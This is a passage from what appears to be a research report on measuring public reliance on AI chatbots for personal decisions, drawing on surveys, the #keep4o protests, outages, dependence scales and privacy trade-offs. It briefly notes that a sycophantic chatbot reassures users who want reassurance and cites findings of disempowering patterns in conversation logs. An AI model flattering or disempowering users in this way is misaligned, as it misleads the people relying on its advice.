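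| Weekly use for personal decisions | 45% of 121 participants, most of them frequent users | *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* | Can't be applied to the public | 15% of all adults |
| Acting without checking elsewhere | 22% of people asking for guidance mention other sources of support | Anthropic | People may check without mentioning it | A fall to 15% with the same classifier |
| Stakes of the decisions | 62% of people with very severe problems say they followed the advice | Luettgau and colleagues | Self-reported, by paid participants | People follow advice on very severe problems as often as on moderate ones |
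| Moral or religious questions | 7% of adult internet users have explored their beliefs with AI | Elon University | Includes factual questions, misses most everyday moral ones | 15% of adult internet users |
| Distress if access ended | 6% of adult internet users would miss it a lot | Elon University | People are guessing how they would feel | 12% of adult internet users |
| Disempowerment patterns in logs | About 8% of relationship and lifestyle conversations have moderate or severe potential | Sharma and colleagues | One company, graded by its own model | 12% in a random sample with the same grader |
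| Guidance share reported by companies | 5.9% of Claude conversations, about 15% of ChatGPT's | Anthropic; Faisal | The definitions differ, and one is unpublished | A rise of half at one company, as a share of personal conversations |

The 15% for weekly use is deliberately high. About half of the people in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* who had ever asked a chatbot about a personal decision did so at least a few times a week. If the same were true of the 10% to 15% of American adults who ask for personal advice, 5% to 8% of adults would ask that often. The real figure is probably lower, because the participants were keener on chatbots than most people. At 15%, weekly use for personal advice would be as common as any use for personal advice is now.

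No single measurement would be enough to show growing reliance. If weekly use and the guidance share rise while people check the answers as often as before, chatbots have become one more source of advice. If people check less and stop being more cautious about severe problems, reliance is growing, even if the number of users stays flat.

A rise in disempowerment has to be measured in a random sample of conversations, because the rise that Sharma and colleagues saw was in conversations that users had chosen to rate. They argue that small distortions can build up as a person acts on one false belief and then faces a situation shaped by it, but they graded each conversation separately, so their study couldn't detect this.

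### What happens when people lose access

Elon University asked the companion users in its survey how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Of these users, 24% would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Many of the 36% may never have talked to AI about personal matters, since using AI for fun was enough to count as a companion user. Those who had could only imagine losing it, and people often misjudge how they would feel about something that hasn't happened.

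In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a companion, 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around it, and some did both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the study's categories.

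These percentages are shares of protest posts, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post. The posts came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Users also still had GPT-5, so someone who relied on ChatGPT for marriage advice could keep asking for it. The protest is therefore better evidence of attachment to one model than of reliance on chatbots.

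Much of the anger was also about how OpenAI had treated its customers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts from the movement by theme. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share discussed OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Another 10% discussed users' rights and AI governance. People who had never asked GPT-4o for advice could still object to losing a product they had paid for.

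Still, some users had clearly lost something they relied on. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they called GPT-4o a substitute for a therapist and its successors "cold" and "robotic". Surveying a random sample of GPT-4o users that week about what they had used it for and what they did instead would have been far more informative than the posts.

### Outages and bans

An outage is a natural experiment because it cuts off all users at once, including people who would not volunteer for a study. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper, examined Reddit discussions of the worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and found emotional attachment, practical reliance and changed habits of thinking. Like the GPT-4o protests, these discussions show how the people who posted felt, but not how common those feelings were.

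Comparing behaviour in places with and without access to chatbots would be more convincing. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to compare software developers there with developers in other countries. The Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. The effect on people who lost access was probably larger, since some Italians got round the ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

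Researchers could apply the same method to personal advice. If people use chatbots in place of human advisers, calls to debt helplines and posts on relationship forums should rise while ChatGPT is down and then fall back. But most outages are short, and someone wondering whether to leave a job can wait until service returns. Many people would also switch to another chatbot. In the Elon survey, 47% of companion users regularly use at least two. So even if helpline calls didn't rise, people might still rely on chatbots.

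### Paying people to stop

Researchers can also ask people to stop using chatbots and record what happens. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, went without language models for four working days and kept diaries. They had come to feel that asking other people questions burdened them. One preferred to get a second opinion from another chatbot. Another was afraid of looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could have looked up. But when they had to ask people, some found them more helpful than the chatbot.

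The study was very small and was about work, and the researchers chose participants because they depended on chatbots. Its most useful idea for studying personal advice is that people don't always know what they would do without a chatbot until they have to go without one.

Zhao and colleagues' trial suggests a behavioural version of Elon's question. They recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. If researchers made the same offer, adjusted for inflation, to a random sample of users each year, the share who refused would measure how much people value access. Because refusing would cost them money, their choices would be stronger evidence than a statement that they would miss AI. However, the measure would cover all uses, including work.

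People who accept the offer may still fail to stop using AI. Of those who finished the two-week break, 19% broke the rule at least once, despite software that blocked AI sites and an $80 bonus for complying. Some may have forgotten, or needed AI for their job.

### Asking AI about one's own use

In the Elon survey, 20% of companion users, or about 5% of adult internet users, said they had used AI to judge whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent. They may have done so out of real worry, or out of curiosity after reading a news story.

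Elon's figure is a poor indicator because a rise could mean either that more people are dependent or that more people are being careful. A chatbot is also an unreliable judge of dependence, since it has only the user's account and, if it is sycophantic, will reassure someone who wants reassurance. The figure would be more useful if Elon also asked what the chatbot replied and whether the person then changed anything.

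### Questionnaires that measure dependence

Psychologists have written several questionnaires to measure dependence on AI. The closest to this subject is the LLM-D12. Six of its twelve statements cover "instrumental" dependence, meaning reliance on a language model for tasks and decisions, and the other six cover "relationship" dependence, meaning reliance on it for company. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, tested the questionnaire on 386 people in Spain, who rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

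| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" | 2.9 |
| "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" | 2.5 |
| "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy" | 2.1 |
| "I share details about my private life with it" | 2.9 |
| "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others" | 1.7 |

The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the average person disagreed with all five, even though the researchers had kept only people who used a chatbot almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one. The average for the whole population would presumably be lower.

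The statements don't specify which decisions they cover. Somebody who asks ChatGPT to choose a chart for a presentation could give the same rating as somebody who asks it whether to have a child. The statistical fit was mixed. The RMSEA, a common measure of the mismatch between the two-part structure and people's answers, was 0.10, and the researchers had treated 0.08 as a poor fit when planning the study. They argue that the RMSEA can be misleading for questionnaires of this kind, and other measures looked acceptable.

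The LLM-D12 also exists in English, Arabic and Turkish, so it could be used to compare countries. But Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) also tested it on regular users with an average age of 25, in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale*. Studies like these can show that the questionnaire works, but not how dependent the populations of Spain or Turkey are.

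Other questionnaires combine several kinds of reliance in one score. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items covering information, emotional support and everyday decisions. A student who uses a chatbot to look everything up and a widower who talks to one every night could get the same total. The scale has no cut-off for dependence, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link Between Social Anxiety and Psychological Resilience* treats the scores as a degree of reliance and not as a sign of addiction, which seems the safer reading.

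The 22-item scale in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* separates emotional, functional and cognitive dependence from loss of control. One of its statements, "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first", would work well in a survey about personal decisions. But the scale was designed for students, and another statement is about handing academic work over to AI.

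Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found the same faults throughout. Researchers combined different kinds of dependence in one score, gave scales names that didn't match their questions, and reused scales for purposes their designers hadn't intended. Many of the scales came from research on addiction to social media, smartphones or gaming, and one study borrowed items from a scale for fast food. More than half of the studies used college or university students as participants, and nearly all were surveys taken at one point in time.

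Scales modeled on addiction rest on the assumption that heavy chatbot use resembles an addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. The assumption fits personal decisions especially badly, because someone can let a chatbot make the most important choice of their life in one calm conversation, with no craving and no trouble stopping.

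One or two good survey statements would be more practical than a whole scale for tracking a population. "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy" would work if it were reworded to specify decisions in one's own life.

### A better way to measure it

The core of a better system would be a yearly survey of a random sample, with fixed wording. Asking about the most recent occasion would help, since few people can summarise a year of chats. Three questions would cover most of what is missing:

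- In the past 30 days, have you asked an AI chatbot what you should do about a decision in your own life?
- The last time you did, what did you do, and whom or what else did you consult first?
- If no chatbot had been available, what would you have done?

A sample of 5,000 adults would include perhaps 600 who had asked a chatbot about a personal or moral decision. Among them, the share who consulted nobody else could differ by about six points from one year to the next through chance alone, so the survey would reliably detect only fairly large changes. Epoch AI's monthly survey and Pew's regular surveys already have the random samples and repeat schedules needed.

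Survey answers need checking against real conversations, as Zhao and colleagues' trial shows. Two weeks after the break ended, the people who had given up AI for longer said they were using it much less than the comparison group. The ChatGPT records of the participants who shared them showed a difference in the same direction, but it was small and could easily have been due to chance. The participants may have overestimated how much they had changed. About three quarters of those who answered the follow-up survey agreed to share these records, which covered the number and length of their sessions, but they might have been less willing to share what they wrote.

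Putting the three questions above to Rutgers University's panel of ChatGPT users would also link what people asked to what they did next.

Companies would also have to count the same thing. OpenAI regularly updates its topic figures, and *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lets anyone reuse and adapt the data. Anthropic has let outside researchers study their own questions using its logs. If both companies applied one published definition of guidance-seeking to their conversations, and tested their classifiers on the same hand-labelled examples, outsiders could compare guidance-seeking on ChatGPT and Claude. Elangovan and colleagues' definition could be a starting point for part of the shared one. Their browser tool flags conversations in which the user or the chatbot treats the model as a source of medical or legal judgement to act on.

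Researchers can find out what people do after a conversation only by asking them later. Anthropic proposes following up with people who have received guidance from Claude, using Anthropic Interviewer, which it already uses for a monthly survey on economic questions. That would be valuable, but the company would be asking its own customers whether its product had given them bad guidance, so an independent body should at least choose the questions and see the answers.

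Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have already followed up with participants in this way in the British trial of chatbot advice, but a single trial can't show a trend.

### The cost in privacy

Chat histories contain information about people who never agreed to take part in a study. If a woman donates hers, the researchers receive her account of her husband's debts, her sister's illness and perhaps a colleague's affair. An archive of such conversations would also attract hackers and lawyers in divorce cases.

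Some methods expose the conversations to more companies. Elangovan and colleagues' tool sends each new exchange, along with part of the recent conversation, to a second language model. By default, that model comes from a different company than the chatbot, which makes the check more independent but also gives the second company the text.

Researchers could instead run a classifier on the participant's own computer and collect only the labels, such as "relationship guidance, high stakes". This would protect participants' privacy, but researchers couldn't check the labels against the conversations. A reasonable compromise would be to collect labels from most participants and full text, with names and identifying details removed, from a small group who agree to share it.

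### When relying on a chatbot is fine

People rely on doctors, accountants and satellite navigation, and most are better off for it. Relying on a chatbot that gives good advice could be sensible too, particularly for someone who can't afford a professional.

Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself, and they argue that losing a skill needn't be harmful either. Someone who has satellite navigation loses little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars, but losing the ability to tell whether one is being treated badly would be more serious.

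Most of the eight indicators don't distinguish reliance on good advice from reliance on bad advice. Weekly use, turning to chatbots first and the guidance share would rise either way. Distress at losing access is also ambiguous, since patients would be upset to lose a good doctor. Less checking of answers, less caution about severe problems and more disempowerment in chat logs are better warnings of harm.

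The most direct test would be whether people follow good advice more often than bad advice. The table compares two invented towns where 80% of chatbots' advice is good.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice that people follow | 80% | 70% |
| Bad advice that people follow | 30% | 70% |
| All advice that people follow | 70% | 70% |
| Consultations in which someone follows bad advice | 6% | 14% |

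A survey that asked only whether people followed the advice would find no difference between the towns. But people in Town B follow bad advice more than twice as often, because they don't distinguish it from good advice.

Measuring this in real life requires someone to grade the advice, but the professionals in the British trial often disagreed about what was harmful. Researchers could start with questions that have checkable answers, such as whether a tenant must leave by a certain date or whether two medicines are safe to take together. For decisions about marriages and families, they would have to ask people months later whether they would make the same choice again, and also ask someone else affected by it.
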